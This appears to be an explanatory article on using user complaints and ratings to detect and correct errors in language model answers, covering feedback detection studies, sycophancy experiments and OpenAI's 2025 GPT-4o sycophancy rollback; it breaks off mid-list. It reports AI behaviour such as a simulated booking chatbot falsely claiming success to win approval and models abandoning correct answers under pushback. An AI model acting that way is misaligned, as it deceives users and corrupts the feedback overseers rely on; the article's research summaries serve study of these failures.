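# Using user feedback to locate errors and trigger revision in language model outputs

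## Detecting, locating and correcting errors in a response

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers, and users often react by pressing a thumbs-down button, complaining, or rephrasing the request. The software around the model can treat such a reaction as evidence about the answer, and use it to start a second attempt or to search for the part of the first answer that went wrong. The judgement comes from outside the model, unlike in self-critique, where the model looks for faults in its own answer.

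Consider a user who asks the price of 3 boxes of 12 pens at £2 a pen with 20% off. The model writes five steps:

1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 36 × 2 = 62
3. 20% of 62 is 12.40
4. 62 − 12.40 = 49.60
5. The answer is £49.60.

Step 2 is wrong. Twice 36 is 72, and the correct price is £57.60. The user replies only "that's wrong". A strong 2026 model would seldom get such a simple calculation wrong, but a simple example makes the error easy to see.

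### How a model samples a response

A language model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a similar fragment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the process. The model uses all the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

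If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A decoder that samples will therefore pick the favourite about 64 times in 100 and something else the other 36. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the favourite's share to 0.869; raising it to 2 cuts the share to 0.453.

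A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always yield the same answer, and asking again achieves nothing. When Verma (2026) was setting up a code experiment for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the model returned a byte-identical program at every retry under greedy decoding. Commercial services, however, can give different answers even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding then shifts the results slightly.

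Suppose that after "36 × 2 =" the model gives 72 a probability of 0.95 and 62 a probability of 0.03. About three sampled answers in a hundred would then contain this error. Once the decoder has picked 62, that number is part of the context and the model calculates the discount from it, so steps 3 and 4 use the wrong number even though their arithmetic is correct.

A second response to the same prompt is sampled independently, so with those probabilities it will very probably contain 72. But if the model nearly always takes "20% off" to mean £20 off, a new sample will nearly always repeat the mistake.

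Wrong answers come disproportionately from questions of this second kind. If a model has a 3% error rate on half of its questions and a 95% error rate on the other half, about 97% of its wrong answers will come from the harder half, where a new attempt also fails 95% of the time. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how often a second attempt will correct a wrong answer.

### Detection, localisation and correction

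Fixing a response can involve three tasks. Error detection means deciding whether the response contains an error. Error localisation means identifying the step, sentence or words where the error was made. Correction means producing a response that removes the error without breaking anything that was right.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction between detection and correction from research on metacognition, or how people monitor and regulate their own thinking. Psychologists in that field treat recognising that something is wrong and producing something better as separable skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) adds localisation between the two and defines all three for arithmetic problems. Given a problem P and a solution S made of steps s₁ to sₙ, detection decides whether S is correct. Localisation applies only to an incorrect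 S and returns the number k of the step where the first error occurs. Correction takes P and S, optionally with k, and produces a new solution whose final answer matches the known correct one.

That last test is looser than the definition of correction above, because a solution can reach £57.60 through two errors that cancel out. The word "optionally" is needed because a model can correct an answer without learning where it failed.

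Locating the first error matters because later steps can inherit its wrong numbers. The model's working differs from a correct solution in steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only step 2 contains a mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask for the first step whose claims cannot be justified from the problem and the earlier steps. Step 3 passes this test because 20% of 62 is 12.40. An omission is harder to locate. If the model had forgotten the discount and answered £72, the error would be a missing line, and every line it did write would be correct.

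It is easy to succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. A customer who has seen the total on a receipt can detect that £49.60 is wrong without reading any of the steps, and so without locating the error. A model can also locate the error but fail to correct the answer. It might change the product in step 2 from 62 to 72 but leave the discount at 12.40 and arrive at £59.60, which is still wrong because every later step has to be recalculated with the new number.

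A model can also correct an error without locating it. A newly sampled response may give £57.60 even though neither the user nor the model has identified step 2 as the mistake. A system that solved every question twice and kept the second answer would correct some errors without even detecting them, but it would also replace some right answers with wrong ones. Researchers who want to know which ability a model lacks therefore have to test each one separately. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, did this by asking models to find mistakes and, in a separate test, telling them where the mistake was and asking them only to correct it.

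How much detecting an error helps to correct it depends on how many answers are possible. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points to the extreme case, a question with two possible answers, where "incorrect" already implies the other one. If the user had asked whether the pens cost less than £50, the model would have answered yes, based on its figure of £49.60, and "that's wrong" would have meant the answer was no. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same feedback leaves three possible answers. When the question asks for a price, it rules out only £49.60.

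### What "that's wrong" settles

If the user is right, the reply settles detection. Users do complain about correct answers, but suppose here that this one has good grounds.

The complaint does not change how likely each step is to be wrong relative to the others. Suppose that, before the complaint, an observer who knew the model's habits put the chance of a first error at 4% for step 2 and 2% each for steps 1, 3 and 4, ignoring step 5, which only copies a number. The total chance of a wrong answer was then 10%. The complaint raises it to 100%, so each step's chance grows tenfold, to 40% for step 2 and 20% each for steps 1, 3 and 4, and step 2 is still twice as suspect as step 1. This holds as long as the user would have objected to any wrong total in the same way. A complaint such as "36 times 2 isn't 62" would change the relative chances, because nobody would write it about an error in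 step 1.

The two words also don't show what kind of error the user means. Perhaps the pens were £2 a box, and the user is complaining that the model misread the question. Rechecking the multiplication would not then produce the answer the user wants.

### Regeneration and revision

A system that acts on a user's complaint has to choose what text to give the model for its second attempt. In regeneration, the system gives the model the original prompt again, without the earlier answer or the complaint. In revision, it includes the earlier answer, the complaint or both.

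Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs*, write revision and regeneration as two functions. Let x be the prompt and M the model, so that the first answer is y = M(x). A revised answer is M(x, y, p), where p is a further prompt asking for a correction. A regenerated answer is M′(x), where the prime marks a change in how the decoder picks tokens. Regeneration uses the user's complaint only as a trigger, meaning that the complaint determines whether the system makes the second call but is not an input to that call.

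Similarly, the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides correction with explicit feedback into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement stage that receives the prompt, response and feedback together. It excludes methods that only sample several answers and choose among them, because they don't refine any of the answers.

Feedback that prompts a revision varies in how much information it contains. For programs that fail a test, Verma distinguishes two kinds of retry. In the first, the model receives its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, much as if a user had said "that's wrong". The second adds the failing input, the expected value and the observed value. This is like a user writing "I expected £57.60 and you gave me £49.60", which gives the right answer but does not identify the faulty step.

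In an ordinary chat, the model revises its earlier answer by default. Developers reach a hosted model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and a basic request carries no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes sending the full conversation every time, and the earlier turns need not have come from the model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. When the user types "that's wrong", a chat application that forwards everything therefore gives the model the question, the five steps and the complaint. To regenerate the answer instead, the application must leave out the steps and the complaint.

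Even a full visible transcript may omit the model's reasoning, because many current models write hidden reasoning before the answer that the user reads. In the multi-turn example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the visible input and output carry over to the next turn but the reasoning does not, although OpenAI now lets developers carry it forward on models that support this. If the five steps were hidden reasoning and the user read only "£49.60", a revising model without that reasoning would have the wrong total in its context but could not inspect step 2.

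### Three ways to respond

Faced with "that's wrong", a system can start again, revise using the complaint, or ask the model to check itself.

| Response | Text the model receives | Who detects the error | Who locates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | The question | The user | Nobody |
| Revise using the complaint | The question, the five steps and "that's wrong" | The user | The model, if anyone |
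| Ask the model to check itself | The question, the five steps and an instruction to look for faults | The model | The model |

Starting again works well if the model produced 62 by chance, but badly if it misunderstands the question. It also discards the correct step, 3 × 12 = 36, along with the mistake. That loses little correct work here, but would lose much more in an answer several pages long.

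When a model revises a response, it can still see its earlier steps. It can recompute each line, find that 36 × 2 is 72, and carry the change through to the end. But every new token depends on the whole context, which now contains the number 62 three times, so the model may repeat the error. The model also has to decide what to change. It might respond to a complaint about another step by removing the discount, which was correct, and offering £62.

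In a self-check, the system withholds the user's verdict and sends an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", a wording that Li and colleagues use for comparison. The model must then work out for itself whether the answer is wrong, which the user has already done. It may well decide that nothing is wrong, since most of the steps do follow from the ones before them.

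A system that knew where the error was could do better by backtracking, which Samanta and colleagues describe as keeping the steps before the first error, deleting the rest and letting the model continue from there. If the system correctly placed the error at step 2, the model would receive the question and "3 × 12 = 36" and would generate step 2 again. If the system wrongly placed the error at step 3, the retained text would end in "36 × 2 = 62", and each new attempt would build on that mistake.

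## How users show dissatisfaction and how well it can be detected

Users rarely express dissatisfaction as clearly as by saying "That's wrong." Many press a button, rephrase the question or leave, and the software has to infer from that behaviour whether the answer met their needs.

### Buttons, edits and silence

Feedback is explicit when a user gives a judgement through a control made for the purpose, such as a thumbs-down button. It is implicit when the software has to infer the judgement from what the user does or writes next. A typed "that's wrong" is implicit by this definition, although some researchers call it explicit because it states the judgement in words.

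A thumbs-down leaves little doubt that the user disliked the answer, but it doesn't show why. Someone given a price of £49.60 might press the button because the price is wrong, or because they wanted a single figure and got five steps. Users also rarely press it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) looked for a substitute that takes users no extra effort. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers reading model responses and tracked their gaze through webcams. A model that predicted the workers' preferences from the text of the responses was right 55% of the time. Using the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

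Use of the regenerate button is harder to interpret, because people press it to get another answer rather than to record a judgement. A user who rejects an answer of £49.60 might press it, but so might a user who likes a poem and wants to see another.

Edits carry more information. If the user opens the answer in a document editor and changes 62 to 72, the edit shows where the error is and gives the right number. Other edits reflect taste, such as changing "The answer is" to "Total:". The chat service receives no record of these edits if the user has pasted the text into another program.

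Silence is the most ambiguous signal. A user who closes the chat after reading £49.60 may have believed it or given up and used a calculator, and the log looks the same in both cases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked 107 people to go through their own ChatGPT conversations and mark the responses that had dissatisfied them. They marked 511 problems. Often they had done nothing in the conversation to address the problem, and when they did try, 72% of the problems stayed unresolved.

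A long conversation doesn't prove that the user is satisfied. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained social chatbots on signals such as the length and sentiment of users' replies. Training for longer conversations could make the chatbots more controversial or unfriendly.

### Five kinds of reply

Written replies give more information than clicks, and researchers have sorted them into types. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced the scheme that later studies most often reuse, which has four negative categories and one positive. For each category, the table gives a possible reply to the pen-price answer and the number of cases that one of the researchers found by hand in 223 English conversations.

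| Category | Possible reply to "The answer is £49.60" | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I need the cost of 3 boxes of pens, 12 in a box, £2 per pen, less 20%." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, 36 × 2 is 72." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that with the discount already taken off?" | 24 |
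| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 different models. Feedback appeared in 77 of the 223.

A user who rephrases a request doesn't mention the earlier answer, so the new message looks like the start of a conversation unless it is compared with the first request. Asking for clarification is the mildest of the negative categories. The user may suspect that £49.60 is wrong, or may accept it and want to know what it includes. The correction category includes both "No, I meant £2 a box", which corrects how the question was read, and "36 × 2 is 72", which corrects the arithmetic. Only 18 of the 92 negative replies, about one in five, included a correction of any kind.

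Praise was rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the whole collection automatically and found about 15 negative replies for every positive one. They think this is because correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings little practical benefit. A system therefore can't treat a missing "thanks" as a sign of failure.

### How often feedback occurs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations to see how feedback develops over a conversation. They took 75 from LMSYS, where many people were comparing models, and 34 from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling error.

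Two of the researchers labelled about 54 of the conversations independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on 85% of the messages. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on all six labels (the five categories plus "no feedback"). Even with the whole conversation in front of them, the annotators disagreed about some messages, particularly about the type of complaint.

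| Position of the user's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Nearly all of this feedback was negative. The rates are probably much higher than in a chat service's overall traffic, because the LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya's group had already found feedback. Users who get what they want may also stop writing, which would leave the later turns to people still trying to fix something.

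At the other extreme, *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated search of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only 4% of them. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers count. Roughly two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M end after a single response, so they have no second user message that could contain feedback.

Liu and colleagues also found that users were not mostly complaining about models refusing to help. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses, and their share was about the same whether the user's next message was negative, positive or picked at random. Some of the rare praise came from users encouraging a model that had just complied with a harmful request.

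### How well a model finds the feedback

Labeling millions of conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label every user message after the first. They gave it the full conversation, a description of each category and four worked examples.

Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are feedback. Recall is the share of all feedback messages that the detector flags. With TP for feedback correctly flagged, FP for other messages wrongly flagged and FN for feedback overlooked,

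precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

GPT-4o-mini reached 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. Of every 1,000 cases in the test, 672 were feedback. The model correctly flagged 241 of these and missed 431. It also wrongly flagged 153 of the other 328. Flagging every case would have given 67% precision and 100% recall, both higher than the model's results.

A system that repairs answers needs to detect only negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini had 29.9% precision and 58.2% recall on this narrower task, so about seven in ten of the messages it flagged as negative feedback were not. The averages that Liu and colleagues report imply that about three quarters of the messages in this second test contained no feedback, compared with one third in the first. This difference makes the two results hard to reconcile, and neither precisely estimates how a detector would perform in use.

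Conversation length seems to affect how well feedback can be detected. GPT-4o-mini detected 69.2% of the feedback when given only a request, a response and the user's reply. That test can't measure precision properly because the user's reply was always feedback.

The first extractor, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues built with the open model Mixtral-8x7B, made a different mix of errors. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of these matched the 101 known cases, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. It never used the category for errors pointed out without a correction, such as "that's wrong". Many of its wrong flags were debatable. For example, after a model explained how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extractor labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

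### Detectors in 2026

The problem persists with newer models. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used labels that Kim's group had collected from ChatGPT users. The detector therefore had to find messages that followed a response the user had privately marked as dissatisfying, whatever the message said, rather than messages that read like complaints to an annotator. Of 824 English messages, 17.8% followed such a response.

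A detector of this kind gives each message a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a message counts as dissatisfied. A lower threshold catches more dissatisfied users but usually flags more contented ones too. Saito and colleagues summarised performance over all thresholds as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. A perfect detector would reach 100%, and one that ranks messages at random would reach about 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages.

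OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message, and 19.9%, barely above chance, when also given the response the user was reacting to. The best methods reached about 33%. One of them was BERT-small, a far smaller and older type of model that the researchers had trained on part of the data. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall because the labels and the measure are different.

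The examples show why more context can make detection worse. One user had asked about a search function and then typed a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". When the GPT models were also given the previous response, they mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction, which the user had not reported. Repeated requests and corrections are also unreliable signals. A user collecting unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", and was dissatisfied with the list the model gave after the first request. In a Japanese conversation, a user began with "No" and corrected the model about a television programme, but had not marked its response as dissatisfying.

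Some of the dissatisfaction may not show in the text. BERT-small scored 33.1% when given the user's reply and 32.0% when given only the model's response, so the reply was hardly better evidence for BERT-small than the response. The data set is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have raised the trained models' scores.

Changed requests can also be hard to tell from ordinary continuations. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) covers follow-up messages that implicitly conflict with the user's earlier requests. Models asked to classify these messages often labelled them normal dialogue.

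Even a correctly detected complaint may concern one user's needs and not a fault in the answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Qwen3-30B to extract negative feedback. A second model judged that 47.9% of the pieces of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the first recipe may have been good.

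### Why users say so little

Dissatisfaction would be easier to detect if people wrote fuller complaints. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what stops them from doing so. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, had little practice with complex tasks. Because the sample is small and the interviews rely on recollection, they are better evidence of what the reasons are than of how common each one is.

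Some participants could see that a response was wrong but couldn't put the problem into words. One knew what they wanted but lacked the adjectives for it, and another found it hard to describe where the elements of a chart should go. They resorted to instructions such as "Improve the flow". The researchers call this the communication barrier and attribute part of it to the models, which rarely ask what an unclear request means.

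Other participants could have explained the problem but didn't bother. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it", said one. This is part of what the researchers call the informativeness barrier, where users give the model too little information to work with. It explains why so much feedback only repeats the request. Angry feedback doesn't necessarily add information either. One participant described yelling at the model three or four times before opening a new chat.

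People had also learned from experience that feedback may not help. Ten of the 16 complained that models lose track of the original goal in a long conversation, and one said that after two or three rounds of feedback the model just reworked its earlier answers. Restarting can then be quicker than explaining, although it throws away everything the user has said so far. The researchers call this loss of a shared goal the common ground barrier. Their fourth barrier, verifiability, concerns the work of checking responses. Models invent facts and sources, and users short of time skim the response or copy it unchecked, so they may never notice an error they would have complained about.

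Participants lost patience quickly. One stopped giving feedback once a model had got basic things wrong more than twice. Another would abandon a task if it still wasn't working after 15 to 20 minutes, and a third accepted poor replies and fixed them by hand. A chat service that counts complaints would not detect when any of the three gave up. Several of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback, and one said ChatGPT had never asked for any.

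Sharma and colleagues then built an interface, FeedbackGPT, to lower these barriers. It includes a separate panel where the model asks short questions to help the user turn a vague reaction into a usable instruction. Twenty people wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the new interface.

### Asking when satisfaction seems low

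*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early chatbot that detected dissatisfaction and asked the user for a better reply. It was called the self-feeding chatbot because it collected its own training data from its conversations. The chatbot made small talk with paid online workers. After each of the worker's messages, a classifier used the latest exchange to estimate the worker's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?"

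Answers to the question contained the detail that spontaneous complaints usually lack. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies that the chatbot could have used word for word, and another 24.5% contained such a reply. The rest either listed several options or gave instructions, such as telling the chatbot to answer the question about having children. Paid workers may be more willing to answer than ordinary users.

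Hancock and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to ask:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching common phrases of dissatisfaction | 91% | 27% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples | 84% | 84% |
| The chatbot's own uncertainty about what to say, with precision held to at least 50% | 50% | 4% |

Phrase matching was seldom wrong when it flagged dissatisfaction, but it missed nearly three quarters of the dissatisfied workers because they didn't use the expected phrases. The workers' reactions were much better evidence of a mistake than the chatbot's uncertainty, which was almost useless, partly because small talk allows many good replies. For example, a chatbot can be uncertain whether to reply "Yes, I love seafood!" or "Yuck, fish is gross" when either would be fine.

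The classifier's scores look far better than those from 2025 and 2026, but its task was easier. Workers rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied. They excluded responses rated 2, which removed many of the doubtful cases.

The self-feeding chatbot saved the worker's suggestion for the next round of training instead of using it to repair the conversation. It cleared its history and asked for a new topic.

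## When dissatisfaction and error come apart

User satisfaction is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is good, so a system that treats complaints as evidence of error will misjudge some answers. Users sometimes reject a correct answer, or complain that it lacks something they never asked for. They also accept wrong answers whose faults they can't see, and praise answers that the model should not have given.

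### Complaints about good answers

Suppose the model correctly prices the pens at £57.60, but the user has forgotten the discount and expects £72. The user replies "that's wrong", as they might have if the model had wrongly answered £49.60. Even a perfect complaint detector would treat the two replies alike, though the complaint about £57.60 is a false alarm. Researchers can't tell from chat logs how common false alarms are, because the logs lack ground-truth labels marking which answers were correct. They instead stage such complaints, using questions whose answers they know.

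A user can also complain about something the request never mentioned, as with the pasta recipe that should have been vegan. Slightly over half of the negative feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected was personal in this way, so it gave little evidence of whether the answer was faulty. They used Gemini-3-Flash to sort the feedback, instructing it to count feedback as relevant to everyone if it identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing information, but not if it reflected taste or the user's own circumstances. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's labels, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

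The line between a personal wish and an omission is often unclear. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Even if the user didn't originally ask for labels, most people who ask for a plot would want them. The distinction hardly matters within one conversation, because the user wants the change and the system should make it. It matters more in training, because penalising the first pasta recipe would teach the model to avoid a good answer to a common question.

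Refusals can annoy users even when the model is right to refuse, but they were too rare in Liu and colleagues' data to explain much of the negative feedback.

### Satisfaction with bad answers

A wrong answer that draws no complaint is a miss. Anyone with a calculator can check £49.60, but many faults are harder to spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately damaged answers for their experiments, including one with a database command for deleting inactive accounts. Without the condition that limits it to inactive accounts, the command deletes every account, but the sentence around it reads just as well.

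In some tasks the user can't see the evidence of an error. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a chatbot that makes bookings through a separate tool. The tool returns an error, but the user sees only the conversation. The simulated user tends to give negative feedback if the chatbot reports the error but is pleased if it claims that the booking succeeded, so the false answer gets better feedback than the true one. A language model played the users, so the simulation doesn't show how often real travellers would react this way.

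Other users knowingly praise responses that a model should not have given, such as compliance with a harmful request. Liu and colleagues used an automated service to score 6,000 user messages for toxicity, and requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than messages picked at random. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were of higher average quality than the rest, perhaps because users were praising good answers to demanding questions.

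### Sycophancy

The harm from a mistaken complaint depends on how the model responds. Rechecking the sum and keeping £57.60 takes only time, but apologising and offering £72 replaces a correct answer with the user's mistake.

Researchers call the tendency to give in to users sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. A model should change its answer when given a good reason, so a change alone is not sycophantic. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models* describes a different classification, based on the outcome, in which giving in is "progressive" sycophancy when the user is right and "regressive" when the user is wrong.

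In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues ran an early large experiment. They asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

GPT-4, the most accurate model in the experiment, changed 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Because about 88% of its initial answers were right, it changed about nine correct answers in every hundred and fewer than four wrong ones, and it didn't always change the wrong ones to the right answer.

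Wording made a large difference. The models lost 7.2 points on average after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither reply contains any information about the question.

### Room to reconsider

Laban and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that such limits can change the result. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers science. The user then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

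| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
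| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the models had room to reason, they corrected many more errors, and the user's objection usually raised accuracy. The two changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance. OLMo-2's replies also show that an apology is poor evidence of a changed answer. On MMLU, it opened 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers.

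Lee derives a simple rule for when challenging every answer helps. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). For OLMo-2 on ARC this threshold is 74.2%, slightly below the 76.6% it started with, so accuracy fell. More accurate models have more to lose. A model that starts at 98% and corrects half of its errors gains only if it abandons no more than about 1% of its right answers. Real users don't challenge every answer, so the outcome in practice also depends on how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss errors.

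The benefit of a long reply may not extend to questions that depend on knowing a fact. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked open models short factual questions and tested the user's objection separately from any answer the user supplied. The bare objection "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers but rarely repaired wrong ones. Objections that stated an answer had a much larger effect. The correct answer repaired many errors, and a plausible wrong one overturned many correct answers. Lee's models could reason about four listed options and choose among them, but reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never learned.

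Models also differ widely in how often they change an answer after an objection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that an objection without content overturned 38.6% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B could demonstrably get right, compared with 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer in response to the same objection that Lee used.

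### Larger models and firmer objections

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Asking "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the verdicts. When the user instead asserted the opposite verdict, the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials on average and from wrong to right in 6.1%. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports 6.3, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The models were also close to guessing, with an average accuracy of 60% before any objection.

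A user who gives reasons can be even more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the prompt suggested a wrong answer along with a justification from another model's mistaken solution. This reduced performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting the suggestion.

Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude 5 families. When a user's suggestion conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise give, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. In half of the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so adopting the suggestion was not always an error. The prompts asked only for the letter of an option, and Lee's results suggest that the rates could change if the models gave fuller replies.

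Opus 5 also changed its answer less often when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. It did so only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Telling models to avoid sycophancy likewise made them less responsive to both users and reliable sources. In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 internal weights that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often but also accepted fewer justified corrections from reliable sources. Efforts to make a model resist mistaken complaints may therefore also make it ignore valid ones.

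### When feedback becomes a reward

When feedback only triggers a second attempt, misleading feedback affects one conversation. Developers also use feedback in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a high reward, so misleading feedback can change the answers that all users receive.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considered this data often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes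 together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the effect. Because the update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the user feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same evidence. It gave the update to a small number of users, and measures such as their thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage were favourable. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A test based on users' approval was unlikely to reveal that the model's responses were tailored too much to winning that approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and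 would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues had demonstrated a more extreme version of this problem five months before the update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users.
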